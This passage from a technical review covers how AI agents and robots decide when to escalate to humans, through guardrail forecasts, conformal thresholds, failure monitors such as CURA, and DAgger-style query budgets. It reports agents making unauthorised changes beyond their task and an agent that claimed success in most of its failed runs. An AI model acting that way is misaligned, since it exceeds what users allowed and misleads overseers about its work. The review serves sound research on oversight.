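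Effects on other people are especially hard to forecast because they depend on what those people do. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested language models as simulators of the board game Diplomacy, in which each player faces six others. Without access to the other players' moves, the simulators overestimated how well plans would work in the real game.

A predictor can also miss a risk because it doesn't keep track of earlier steps. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs risky and harmless office workflows that end in the same action. In one risky workflow, an agent sends a campaign draft to a marketing platform, which is a problem only because the draft contains internal prices. A checker given only the final action caught 9% of such violations, while one that first worked out the current state, including approvals and data sensitivity,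 caught 96%. SafePred's world model receives at most seven recent steps, so in a long task it may no longer have the information that the prices came from an internal document.

### When a wrong forecast still improves safety

To test whether agents use a forecast's content, Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanation in the gate's feedback with irrelevant text. Qwen's safety score in the digital workflows rose from 85.1 to 88.6, but its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM also became safer and completed less, while Gemini got worse on both measures.

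The gate still used the original risk judgement in this test, so the result shows that blocking can improve safety even without a useful explanation, not that the forecast was worthless. An agent given no useful reason for a refusal may also accomplish less, and so have fewer chances to break a rule.

When the gate's risk judgement was reversed, so that it allowed the actions it would have stopped and stopped the rest, Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score was only 13.7. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety but only 4.7 for completion. A guardrail's safety score therefore means little unless the agent also completes its tasks.

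The team also tried replacing the forecasts with actual results, which it got by running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, but Qwen and GLM did about as well as with ordinary forecasts. An agent that knows the result of one action can still make a bad choice later.

In one household case, an agent was about to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the simulator didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model scored the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, and the gate let the agent pour although the power strip was still on. The failed precaution should have triggered a question to a person.

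Training a predictor for safety seems to work better than prompting a general model. Xiong and colleagues trained a guard called VANGUARD on about 75,000 examples from simulated runs, rewarding its forecasts for matching what happened next and for leading to correct safety judgements. On LPS-Bench, which tests long plans by computer-using agents, the rate of unsafe outcomes fell from 84.2% without a guard to 7.5% with VANGUARD. The rate was 21.1% with a version that didn't forecast, and 5.3% when the guard was given the actual future outcomes. Better forecasts would therefore have added little on this benchmark, though the training examples came from a fixed set of risk types.

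### Effects that no rule mentions

A forecast leads to a question only if the predictor mentions the effect and the system treats it as worth asking about. SafePred can fail the second condition even when the forecast is right. Its world model considers whether an action is irreversible, but the risk score counts only broken rules. In the branch incident, it might correctly predict that colleagues' branches would disappear from the server and still give a score of zero, because no rule mentions branches. The general rule about serving the user's goal may not help, since deleting old branches appears to be the goal.

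Zhao and colleagues came close to testing this when they scored predictors against a task's rules without showing them those rules. Some predictors received only rules from other tasks or, in the household environment, general safety advice. In the household environment, high accuracy often came with low recall. The hazards there were ordinary, so recall could be lower still for effects that nobody had thought about.

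One response is to add new risks to the list as they arise. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) describes a guardrail in which a language model decides whether a situation matches a known risk or needs a new category, which it then adds to a library. This approach still depends on the model recognising a new danger the first time it occurs.

Another approach is whitelisting, which doesn't require a rule describing the harm. *Task Success Is Not Enough* found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. In one task, the user asked only for a reply to a client's complaint, but four of the eleven models also commented on a linked internal ticket.

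The same paper tested two extra instructions on 115 of its riskier tasks. One told the agent to list all its intended changes before making any. The other told it to stop and ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named. The table shows how often each model still made an unauthorised change.

| Model | No extra instruction | List changes first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
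| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% | 20.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% | 13.0% | 7.0% |

Having the agent list its changes before acting produced a statistically significant improvement only for Qwen. An agent can correctly predict that it will comment on a ticket and still think the comment is helpful. Having it ask for approval first worked better because asking depended on whether the user had named the target, not on whether the agent expected harm. But asking lowered task completion by 13 to 17 points, compared with 2 to 7 points for listing changes.

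The benchmark counts only the agent's own changes to emails, calendars and tickets, so it wouldn't detect a knock-on effect like the lighting software breaking after the driver update. None of these studies measures how often a predictor describes a harmful effect that no rule covers.

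## How can the threshold for asking be set to a chosen error rate?

An agent needs a threshold to decide when to ask based on a risk score or a confidence level. Leaving the choice of threshold to the model gives unpredictable results. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that language models behave as if each had its own hidden threshold for escalating, which can't be predicted from the model's design or size. On tasks with two possible answers, the implied thresholds of Qwen3.5-9B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B differed by 25 percentage points, and those of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38.

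Conformal prediction sets the threshold outside the model, using held-out examples. Whoever deploys the agent picks an error rate, such as 10%, and the method finds a threshold that keeps the average error rate at or below it.

### A threshold from 99 examples

Suppose a language model has to work out which file a user wants deleted. Someone collects a calibration set of 99 past requests that the model never trained on, along with the right file for each. The score for each request is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right file, so a high score means the model was badly wrong.

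In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) set the threshold at the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest of $n$ calibration scores, where $\alpha$ is the chosen error rate. Here $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

The rule works because, if a new request comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. If that score is 0.7, the agent keeps every file to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.3. The files it keeps will include the right one at least 90% of the time, a percentage called the method's coverage.

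The guarantee holds however bad the model is. But with a poor model, the agent has to keep many files to be sure of including the right one, so it learns little about which one is right.

Coverage also depends on which examples happen to be in the calibration set. With 99 examples and a 10% target error rate, the true coverage is typically within about 3 percentage points of 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 examples, which usually gives coverage between 88% and 92%. Lower error rates require more examples, at least 99 for a 1% rate and at least 999 for a 0.1% rate. With fewer, no threshold is high enough, and the agent has to keep every option.

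An extension called conformal risk control limits the average loss instead of the number of errors. It picks a threshold at which the average loss on the calibration set is at most $\alpha - (B-\alpha)/n$, where $\alpha$ is now the target loss, $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $n$ is the number of calibration examples. Suppose a wrong deletion can waste up to 1,000 minutes and the user will accept an average loss of 5 minutes per decision. With 999 examples, the average calibration loss must be at most about 4 minutes. With 99 examples, the limit is negative, so no threshold qualifies. The method therefore needs more examples when a rare mistake can do more damage.

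### KnowNo: act on one option, ask about several

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. In its system, KnowNo, a language model suggests four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and the system discards those below a threshold. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

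In one of their examples, a person tells the robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. Suppose the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.3, and the model gives 0.5 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one. It keeps both, so it asks. If the model gave 0.9 to the plastic bowl, the robot would keep only that option and go ahead.

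Tasks with several steps need stricter calibration. If a robot includes the right option 90% of the time at each of five steps, and its errors are independent, it completes the whole task correctly only 59% of the time. Ren and colleagues treated each complete task as one calibration example and scored it by its worst step, so that the chosen error rate applies to whole tasks. They used 400 examples, which took about four hours to label for tasks with several steps.

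KnowNo's results come from 2023 language models and are now mainly of historical interest. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who had revealed only some of their preferences. With a target success rate of 75%, KnowNo completed 74% of the tasks and asked for help at 58% of steps. A robot that never asked completed 38%. A simpler method, which keeps adding options until their total probability reaches a set level, completed 72% but asked at 72% of steps.

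A weaker model led to more questions, as the theory predicts. In a kitchen task, the robot asked in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5, but it chose the right plan 87% of the time with either model.

KnowNo addresses uncertainty about what the user wants, and its options describe only what the robot will do. If moving the plastic bowl will also scratch the counter, the robot can still be left with a single option and move the bowl without asking. The guarantee also assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses and that people answer truthfully.

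### Choosing among imagined outcomes

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) applies the threshold to predicted outcomes instead of proposed actions. Its method, uncertainty-aware policy steering, is for robots with a learned controller that can suggest several movements in the same situation.

The robot first samples ten possible movements. The outcome is often hard to predict from a single short movement, so a world model predicts the camera images that would follow, the controller suggests its next movement from the last predicted image, and the two alternate until the outcome is clear. A Gemini model then describes each outcome in words, such as "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole." The system merges descriptions that mean the same thing and adds "none of the above" as an option. Another Gemini model estimates how likely each option is to be what the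 user wants, and the system uses the conformal threshold to remove the unlikely ones.

If one outcome remains, the robot carries out the movement that leads to it. If several outcomes remain, it asks the user a question, rewrites the instruction to include the answer, and checks again. If only "none of the above" remains, the controller probably can't do the task, so the robot asks a person to take over and guide its arm. It later uses these corrections to train a small addition to the controller.

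The calibration score for a whole task is

$$\kappa = 1 - \min_{i}\, \min_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_i^*} P(y \mid x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is what the model sees at check $i$ and $\mathcal{Y}_i^*$ is the set of all correct options at that check. The inner minimum makes this stricter than KnowNo, which guarantees only that at least one acceptable option survives. Here all of them survive with the chosen probability, so the robot is less likely to guess at a preference the user hasn't stated.

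The model was overconfident, so its probabilities had to be improved before calibration. Suppose a user says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten sampled movements use the right-hand hole. When asked directly, the model assigns a high probability to the right-hand hole and doesn't account for the chance that the user is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues instead have it list what the user might mean, estimate the probability of each meaning, and then judge the options under each one. If it estimates a 30% chance that the user means the left-hand hole, "none of the above" gets about 30%, which may be enough for the robot to ask.

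The team tested the method on a real Franka arm, which put a cup into one of two bins or a block into one of two holes, and on a simulated task of placing a nut on a peg. They calibrated it on 80 cases per task with a coverage target of 85%, which it met on all three. Having the model reason step by step before giving its probabilities worked badly and often made the robot ask in almost every case.

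Asking also improved the robot's success rate. With ambiguous instructions in the cup task, the controller alone succeeded in 35% of 20 runs. Adding an uncalibrated model that checked the outcomes raised this to 50%, but the robot took a wrong action in 40% of runs. With calibration and questions, it succeeded in 65% and took a wrong action in 10%. After training on the corrections, it succeeded in 80%, but wrong actions rose to 20%. This increase is only two runs, but it suggests that a more capable robot may stop asking in some cases where it should ask.

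Yuan and colleagues measured human effort as the share of steps in which a person intervened, and counted each question as one step.

| Task | Policy steering | Person watches and steps in | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup into bin | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Block insertion | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Simulated nut and peg | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Ensemble disagreement led to unnecessary calls for help because it measures differences between movements. A robot can pick up a cup in several ways that all work, and it doesn't need help when its predictors disagree about which to use. The close result in block insertion understates the benefit over human monitoring because the middle column excludes the time a person spends watching.

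The guarantee depends on the method's predictions and descriptions being correct and complete. In the cup task, the prompt called for one sentence about where the cup ended up. If the arm knocked over a glass on the way, the description would probably omit it, and nobody would be asked about it. The test instructions for the cup task also came from the same list as the calibration instructions, so the results are little evidence of how well the method handles unfamiliar requests.

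### Alarms for computer-using agents

Agents rarely report that something has gone wrong, though such reports would be an easy signal for when to ask for help. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on qwen3.7-plus on 361 desktop tasks. It scored 82.9, above the human reference of 72.4, but it ended 64 of its 71 failed runs by claiming success. It never used the command for declaring failure.

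CURA is a monitor that watches the agent's behaviour from outside. At each step it combines six signals into a score $S_t$. They include the amount of text the agent produces, phrases such as "going in circles", and screens that look different from what successful runs would lead it to expect. CURA then keeps a running total,

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5),$$

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. One odd step soon fades from the total, but a long series of them builds up. With the threshold of 16.97 that Kumar and colleagues used for a 10% limit on false alarms, an agent that scored 1.5 at every step would set off the alarm at step 17.

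Learn-then-Test, a method related to conformal prediction, can set the threshold. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step, testing each value on held-out successful runs. It stops when it can no longer confirm that the false-alarm rate is within the chosen limit. The limit then holds with 95% confidence.

| Limit on false alarms | False alarms in successful runs | Failures caught | Median steps before the run ended |
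|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

At the 10% limit, CURA raised an alarm in about 30 of the 71 failed runs and 19 of the 290 successful ones. Most alarms were justified, but CURA missed about 41 failures. An alarm based only on the number of tokens caught 34% of failures at a similar false-alarm rate.

The alarms were still useful for directing attention. Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the failed tasks and called in Claude Opus 5 as a supervisor whenever CURA raised an alarm at the 20% limit. The supervisor was called in on 38 runs, and 23 tasks succeeded. The same number succeeded when Claude Opus 5 planned all 70 tasks from the start. A person could act as the supervisor instead, though the experiment didn't test how well people respond to these alarms.

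CURA is best at detecting agents that struggle for a long time. At the 10% limit, it caught 61% of failures in tasks that used several applications, 22% in browser tasks, and none in document or media-player tasks, where agents tended to fail quickly and confidently. An agent that deletes colleagues' branches with one command would look similarly quick and confident. Because CURA detects failed tasks, it may also miss a run that achieves its goal but does damage along the way.

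Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, surveyed a core set of 120 papers and tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps. Agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run.

The survey also shows that accurate confidence at each step doesn't give accurate confidence for the whole run. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence at each of ten steps and is right 90% of the time at each one. About 35% of runs will be error-free if its errors are independent, but 90% will be if the errors all fall in the same runs. In the survey's own tests, errors at different steps were correlated, so multiplying the agent's confidence at each step would give the wrong probability of an error-free run.

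### What familiar examples can promise

CURA sets its threshold using only runs that went well, and UNISafe uses only familiar ones. This limits needless escalations, because few familiar and acceptable cases will score above the threshold. It gives no guarantee about missed escalations, because the calibration set contains no harmful effects.

The guarantee limits only false alarms, so it holds even if the scores are random numbers. With random scores and a threshold set for 10% false alarms, the agent would ask for approval of 10% of acceptable effects and miss 90% of harmful ones. A better score catches more harmful effects, but only testing can show how many. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, a filter for toxic comments was calibrated on harmless comments to flag no more than 10% of them, and it caught 70% of the toxic ones.

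To limit missed escalations, the agent needs examples of effects that users rejected. Suppose it has risk scores for 99 of them and asks whenever a new effect scores at least as high as the 10th-lowest of these scores. By the same ranking argument as before, it will ask about at least 90% of future effects that users would reject, provided they resemble the 99. Rejected effects are scarce in the data because users approve most requests and many harmful effects never led to a request.

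The guarantee also holds only on average. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B, where a method that is always right about group A and always wrong about group B has 90% coverage. If one effect in ten is unfamiliar, an agent could meet a 90% target while handling every unfamiliar effect wrongly. Setting a separate threshold for each group solves this for groups with enough examples, but an unfamiliar kind of effect doesn't have enough.

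The reviewer's misses add to the threshold's. If the threshold escalates 90% of harmful effects and the reviewer catches 90% of those, only 81% of all harmful effects are stopped.

### Effects of a kind nobody has seen

Coverage can fall short even when nothing about the agent's work has changed, because some kinds of effect are so rare that the calibration set doesn't include them. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, proved that if a standard method chooses only among categories it has seen, then

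$$P(\text{right answer included}) \ge 1 - \alpha - P(\text{new category}).$$

The last term can be large. If half of all cases belong to new categories, coverage can't exceed 50%, whatever the target.

An agent can estimate that term by counting the categories that have come up exactly once. If there are $M_1$ of them among $n$ examples, the estimate is $(M_1+1)/(n+1)$. Suppose an agent has a record of 99 side effects, and 14 categories appear only once. The chance that the next effect belongs to a new category is then about 15%, and coverage meant to be 90% could be as low as 75%.

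Xie and colleagues restore the guarantee with a "joker", an extra option that stands for every category not yet seen. Their method removes the joker only if there is enough evidence that the case is familiar. That evidence comes from these counts and from whether the case looks like a rare one. An agent would have a reason to ask if the joker remained. KnowNo's "an option not listed here" has a similar purpose, but its probability comes from the language model, which may be overconfident.

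The team tested the joker on celebrity photographs, with a coverage target of 80%. When the sample was small, many test photographs showed people who weren't in the sample, and the standard method missed the target. The method with the joker met the target at every sample size.

But the joker's guarantee still holds only on average. In simulated data where new categories were very rare, the method always left the joker out, so it never covered a new category, yet it still met its overall target. Similarly, if unfamiliar effects make up 1% of an agent's work, an agent with a 10% error allowance could miss all of them and stay within that allowance.

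The method also relies on the agent to recognise that a category is new, so it fails when coarse categories make a new effect look familiar, as with .env.old.

### When conditions change

All these guarantees depend on new cases coming from the same source as the calibration set. Kumar and colleagues found that the false-alarm rate of their frozen monitor tripled when they gave the agent a different planner, and concluded that the threshold needs recalibrating after such a change.

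If the mix of cases changes in a known way, the agent can correct the threshold by giving more weight to calibration examples of the cases that have become more common. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a medical system calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults but used mostly on adults, so the adult examples should get more weight. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of case that has no calibration examples.

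For gradual changes, the possible drop in coverage is limited by the distance between the old and new distributions, measured from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a distance of 0.05, coverage of 90% can fall to about 80%. At 0.45, it can fall to zero, so there is no longer any guarantee.

An agent can also adjust its threshold as it works. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, describe a robot that predicts a range of actions its human teacher might take, and asks for help when the range gets too wide. Whenever the teacher shows it the right action, the robot updates the width:

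$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \frac{\gamma_t}{p_t}(\text{err}_t - \alpha).$$

$q_t$ sets the width of the range, $\gamma_t$ is the step size, and $p_t$ is the chance of getting feedback at time $t$. $\text{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss, when the teacher's action falls outside the range, and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma_t/p_t = 1$, each miss adds 0.9 to $q$ and each success subtracts 0.1, so the width settles where one action in ten is a miss. Dividing by $p_t$ gives each piece of feedback more weight when feedback is rare.

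Zhao and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that had learned to wipe away a line with straight strokes. When the teacher switched to a zigzag, the range widened, and the robot asked for help more often and learned the new motion faster than one that relied on ensemble disagreement.

The long-run error rate approaches the target for any sequence of cases, including unfamiliar ones. But like Cao and Bansal's filter, the robot adjusts only after a mistake, so it can't prevent the first one. It also needs feedback on some of the actions it takes without asking, or it would never find out that its threshold was wrong. A software agent would need a reviewer to spot-check some of the actions it didn't escalate. Those checks also take up human attention. Some robots set their thresholds to fit a fixed amount of human help instead of a target error rate.

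## How do robots ask for help within a limited budget of human attention?

A query budget limits how often a robot may ask for help, which is useful when the person helping has other work or supervises several robots. Many methods for working within such a budget come from interactive imitation learning, in which a robot learns a task by copying a person who can take over the controls while the robot practises.

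### Watching the robot or waiting for its call

A robot that copies recorded demonstrations has no example to follow when a small error takes it somewhere the person never went. The DAgger (dataset aggregation) algorithm lets the robot act and asks the person for the right action in every state it reaches. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, note that human drivers who provide these labels steer badly when the car doesn't respond to their steering, and that the constant labelling exhausts them.

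In human-gated methods, a person watches the robot and takes over when it seems to need help. This uses human judgement but demands constant attention. In robot-gated methods, the robot decides when to ask for help, so the person can do other things, but the robot needs a trigger for asking.

Zhang and Cho's method, SafeDAgger, trains a classifier to predict whether the robot's next action will differ from the person's by more than a set amount. If so, the person takes over. Zhang and Cho tested it in a racing simulator with a rule-based driver in place of a person. A car trained only on demonstrations drove the test tracks perfectly when it could hand over control this way, which it did 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic.

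*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) adds ensemble disagreement as a second trigger. Skilled people avoid danger, so a state unlike any they demonstrated is probably closer to danger.

*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) keeps SafeDAgger's trigger for calling a person but changes when the robot takes back control. During an intervention, the robot compares the actions it would take with the person's, and resumes only when the gap is well below the level that triggers a call. This leads to fewer, longer interventions. In ten trials of folding fabric with a real robot, control switched between the robot and the person 21 times with LazyDAgger and 53 times with SafeDAgger, and the robot succeeded eight times instead of twice.

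### The cost of an interruption

The same group's next method, ThriftyDAgger, was the first of this family to let the user set a budget directly. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, define the burden on the person as

$$B = C \cdot (L + I),$$

where $C$ is the expected number of interventions in one attempt at the task, $L$ is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and $I$ is the average length of an intervention. The unit of time is one robot action. Suppose switching costs 20 units. Ten interventions of two actions each then cost 220 units, while two interventions of ten actions each cost only 60, although the person performs 20 actions either way.

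The user's budget, $\alpha$, is the share of time steps at which the robot may call for help. It limits $C$ but not $I$, so it controls the burden only when switching takes much longer than helping.

### Two scores and one budget

ThriftyDAgger has the robot ask for help when either of two scores is too high. One is a novelty score, which again measures ensemble disagreement, here as the variance among the actions that five networks output.

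The risk score is

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat{Q}(s,a),$$

where $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ estimates the chance that the robot will reach its goal if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then continues on its own. The estimate is trained towards 1 in goal states. In any other state, it is trained towards $\gamma$ times the estimate for the next step, where $\gamma$ is 0.9999. Information about success therefore spreads backwards from the goal. If the robot usually fails once the ring it is carrying gets wedged against a post, the risk score will be high in that position.

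The robot sets both thresholds from its own history. With a budget $\alpha$ of 1%, it sets the novelty threshold at the level that only 1% of past states exceeded (the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile), and it sets the risk threshold the same way. It recalculates both after every attempt. The robot takes back control when its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is below the median risk of past states.

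Because each score gets the whole budget, the two together can exceed it. The share of past states that would trigger a call is

$$P(\text{novel or risky}) = 2\alpha - P(\text{novel and risky}).$$

The total rate of calls for help ranges from $\alpha$, if the same states are the most novel and the most risky, to $2\alpha$, if no state is both. In one experiment with a 1% budget, Hoque and colleagues measured rates of 1.15% for novelty calls and 0.79% for risk calls. They describe both as approximately within the budget, but the total is 1.94%. Giving each score half the budget would prevent this overrun.

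Like a conformal threshold, a quantile becomes unreliable when conditions change. If a robot moves to an unfamiliar building, more states will look novel and it will exceed its budget. Once a robot has become reliable, it will still ask for help in its riskiest 1% of states, however safe they are.

### Familiar but delicate moments

Hoque and colleagues argue that novelty alone isn't enough to decide when a robot should ask for help, because many tasks include a "bottleneck", a familiar step that leaves little room for error. For example, a robot may have seen a fork brought close to someone's mouth many times, so its networks predict similar actions, but a small error still matters. A large difference between the robot's action and the person's is also a poor guide to danger, because it may be harmless while the arm moves through empty space but not while it is grasping something.

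They tested this on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and place it over a post. Each method started from 30 demonstrations and trained for 10,000 steps. They then measured how often the robot succeeded, both alone and when it could get help.

| Method | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24% | 85% |
| LazyDAgger | 48% | 55% |
| Person watches and steps in | 57% | 100% |
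| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 49% | 90% |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 49% | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger, both | 73% | 100% |

Removing either score lowered the success rate by 24 points. But better performance took more of the person's time. The robot asked for help about equally often over all of training with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger, but the person controlled it for 42% of the steps with ThriftyDAgger and 10% with LazyDAgger. By the group's formula, ThriftyDAgger placed a greater burden on the person in this experiment, although it kept roughly to its budget.

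The advantage over a watching person was less clear on other tasks. In simulated block stacking, ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 52% of trials, compared with 56% for a robot trained with a person deciding when to step in. On a real surgical robot that threaded a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 12 of 15 trials, compared with 10 for the person-led method. Both methods succeeded in all 15 when help was available.

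### Ten people, three robots and a card game

The best evidence that ThriftyDAgger saves attention comes from a study in which ten people each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. Between calls, they played Concentration, a game of finding matching pairs among face-down cards. A chime signaled when they should stop playing and help. When the method required them to watch the robots, they didn't play.

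| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Card pairs found | Rings placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person watches and steps in | 10.6 | 198 | – | 5.1 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 | 5.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 | 9.2 |

With ThriftyDAgger, people found 58% more pairs than with LazyDAgger, the next best method, and the robots placed 80% more rings. If each interruption takes as much time as ten actions, the burden is about 258 units with ThriftyDAgger, 320 with LazyDAgger and 455 with SafeDAgger. When people did nothing but watch the robots, the robots placed no more rings than with LazyDAgger, and people reported more frustration, probably because three robots are hard to follow at once.

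Larger fleets still use human monitors. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two people supervising twelve real robots. One walks among the robots, resets their workspaces and signals when a robot needs help, and the other takes control remotely. A learned model can also trigger a takeover. Over repeated rounds of training, the robots reached success rates of 80–95% on four tasks.

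### Predicting whether help will help

More recent methods try to learn when a person would step in. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) trains a score towards −1 for the expert's own actions and +1 for robot actions that differ from them. Part of the score also spreads to earlier steps, so the robot can ask for help before it makes a mistake. In a driving simulator, with about 2,000 steps of expert help, the car completed 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert. The expert was another neural network, which the researchers assumed was always right.

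Human supervisors do not always give useful help. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels and could intervene once per tunnel by giving it a point to drive to. The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the 5 experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to free itself. After a novice's help, the robot did not explore significantly more ground than it did alone. Yet among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10 and experienced operators 6.8. Most participants, especially the novices, preferred the robot to ask for help.

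Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, used this data to train a robot to call for help when help is likely to be useful. A network takes in recent information about the robot's movement, the area it has explored and the obstacles around it, and estimates the long-term value of calling and of carrying on alone. The robot takes whichever option has the higher estimate. The network also learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much with help.

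In training, a call for help earns 6 to 11 points if the help is useful, depending on how much new ground the robot then covers, and loses 1 point if the help is useless. An unanswered call earns 1 point if the robot stays stuck and loses 1 if it frees itself. The robot has no explicit budget and isn't penalized for using a person's time when the help works, so it saves attention only by avoiding unproductive calls.

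The team first tested the method on simulated novices and experts modelled on the 27 participants, with 50 runs for each group. They compared it with a fixed rule that calls for help when the robot has barely moved for 12 seconds or has found no new ground for 10 seconds.

| Simulated helper | Area explored: fixed rule | Area explored: learned | Recovery time: fixed rule | Recovery time: learned |
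|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 199 m² | 232 m² | 71 s | 29 s |
| Novice | 190 m² | 217 m² | 101 s | 41 s |

Novices with the learned policy did better than experts with the fixed rule, so better timing made up for some lack of skill. Experts still did better than novices when both had the learned policy. The simulated helpers always responded immediately, and real people don't always do that.

Twenty people then each supervised a real four-legged Spot robot for three ten-minute sessions as it explored outdoors. They also had to check the labels on objects the robot had detected, so they couldn't watch it constantly.

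| Measure | No calls | Fixed rule | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Calls per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Calls that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

These averages imply that calls that brought no useful help fell from about nine per session to four, while useful calls fell only from about eight to seven. Recovery time, people's trust in the robot and their ratings of the calls' usefulness did not improve significantly. Most participants were novices, so the comparison with experts relies on the simulation, which drew on only a few experienced operators.

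### When the task succeeds and something else breaks

Most of these robots ask for help because they might fail at the task, but an agent can complete its task and still cause harm through an unfamiliar side effect. ThriftyDAgger's risk score would be close to zero for the command that deletes colleagues' branches, because the command will almost certainly work. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robots that handle objects, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn against treating task success as evidence of safety. They also say that methods for calling for help when uncertain are immature.

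Designers could adapt the risk score by counting a goal state as a success only if the robot has changed nothing the user would object to. But the robot would need to learn from examples of objectionable changes, which are scarce. The novelty score has a different weakness, since it measures how unfamiliar the situation is, not how unfamiliar the outcome would be.

SafeDAgger's trigger may transfer better because it responds to any departure from what the person would do, whatever the reason. If people always walk around a carpet, a robot about to cut across it would ask for help, even though the shortcut helps with the task. However, the robot can't tell whether people avoid the carpet out of habit or because it is fragile, so some of its requests would be unnecessary. It also has little evidence about what people would do in situations nobody has demonstrated.

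The burden formula applies to approvals. An answer is usually short, so most of the burden comes from switching attention and understanding the request. If switching takes a reviewer 3 minutes and each answer takes 30 seconds, ten questions take 35 minutes if asked separately and 8 if asked together. Asking them together requires the agent to postpone all ten effects, though, and a long list may add to approval fatigue.

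A budget also needs a rule for what happens when it runs out. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, built a household robot that asks what its user wants, which is closer to asking for permission than calling for rescue. Once it has used up its questions, it acts on its best guess. He and colleagues score the robot by

$$U = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \text{questions per step}}.$$

A robot that is right 60% of the time without asking scores 0.6. If it asks at every second step, it must be right 90% of the time to score the same. In tests with simulated people, asking improved both accuracy and this score. But like Chow's rule, the score counts all errors equally. When a side effect could do serious damage, an agent with no questions left should abstain instead of guessing.

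Predicting whether help will be useful is also harder for approvals. Jiang and colleagues' robot can measure the ground it covers within seconds of getting help, but the harm from a wrongly approved deletion may not appear for weeks, and a rejected action gives no evidence of what it would have done. The tunnel robot carries on alone when help looks unlikely to be useful, whereas an agent about to delete files should not go ahead.

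## Can an agent avoid irreversible harm while asking ever fewer questions?

An agent with a fixed query budget keeps asking at the same rate however much it has learned. Users would prefer one that asks often at first and rarely later, as a new employee does. Learning theorists have shown that such an agent can also avoid irreversible harm under fairly strong assumptions, but the number of questions is enormous outside the simplest environments.

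### Why trial and error fails

Theorists usually judge a learning agent by its regret, the total reward it loses compared with a reference policy, such as the best one available. A typical guarantee is that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. An agent can achieve this by trying every action, keeping the ones that work, and making up for its early losses later.

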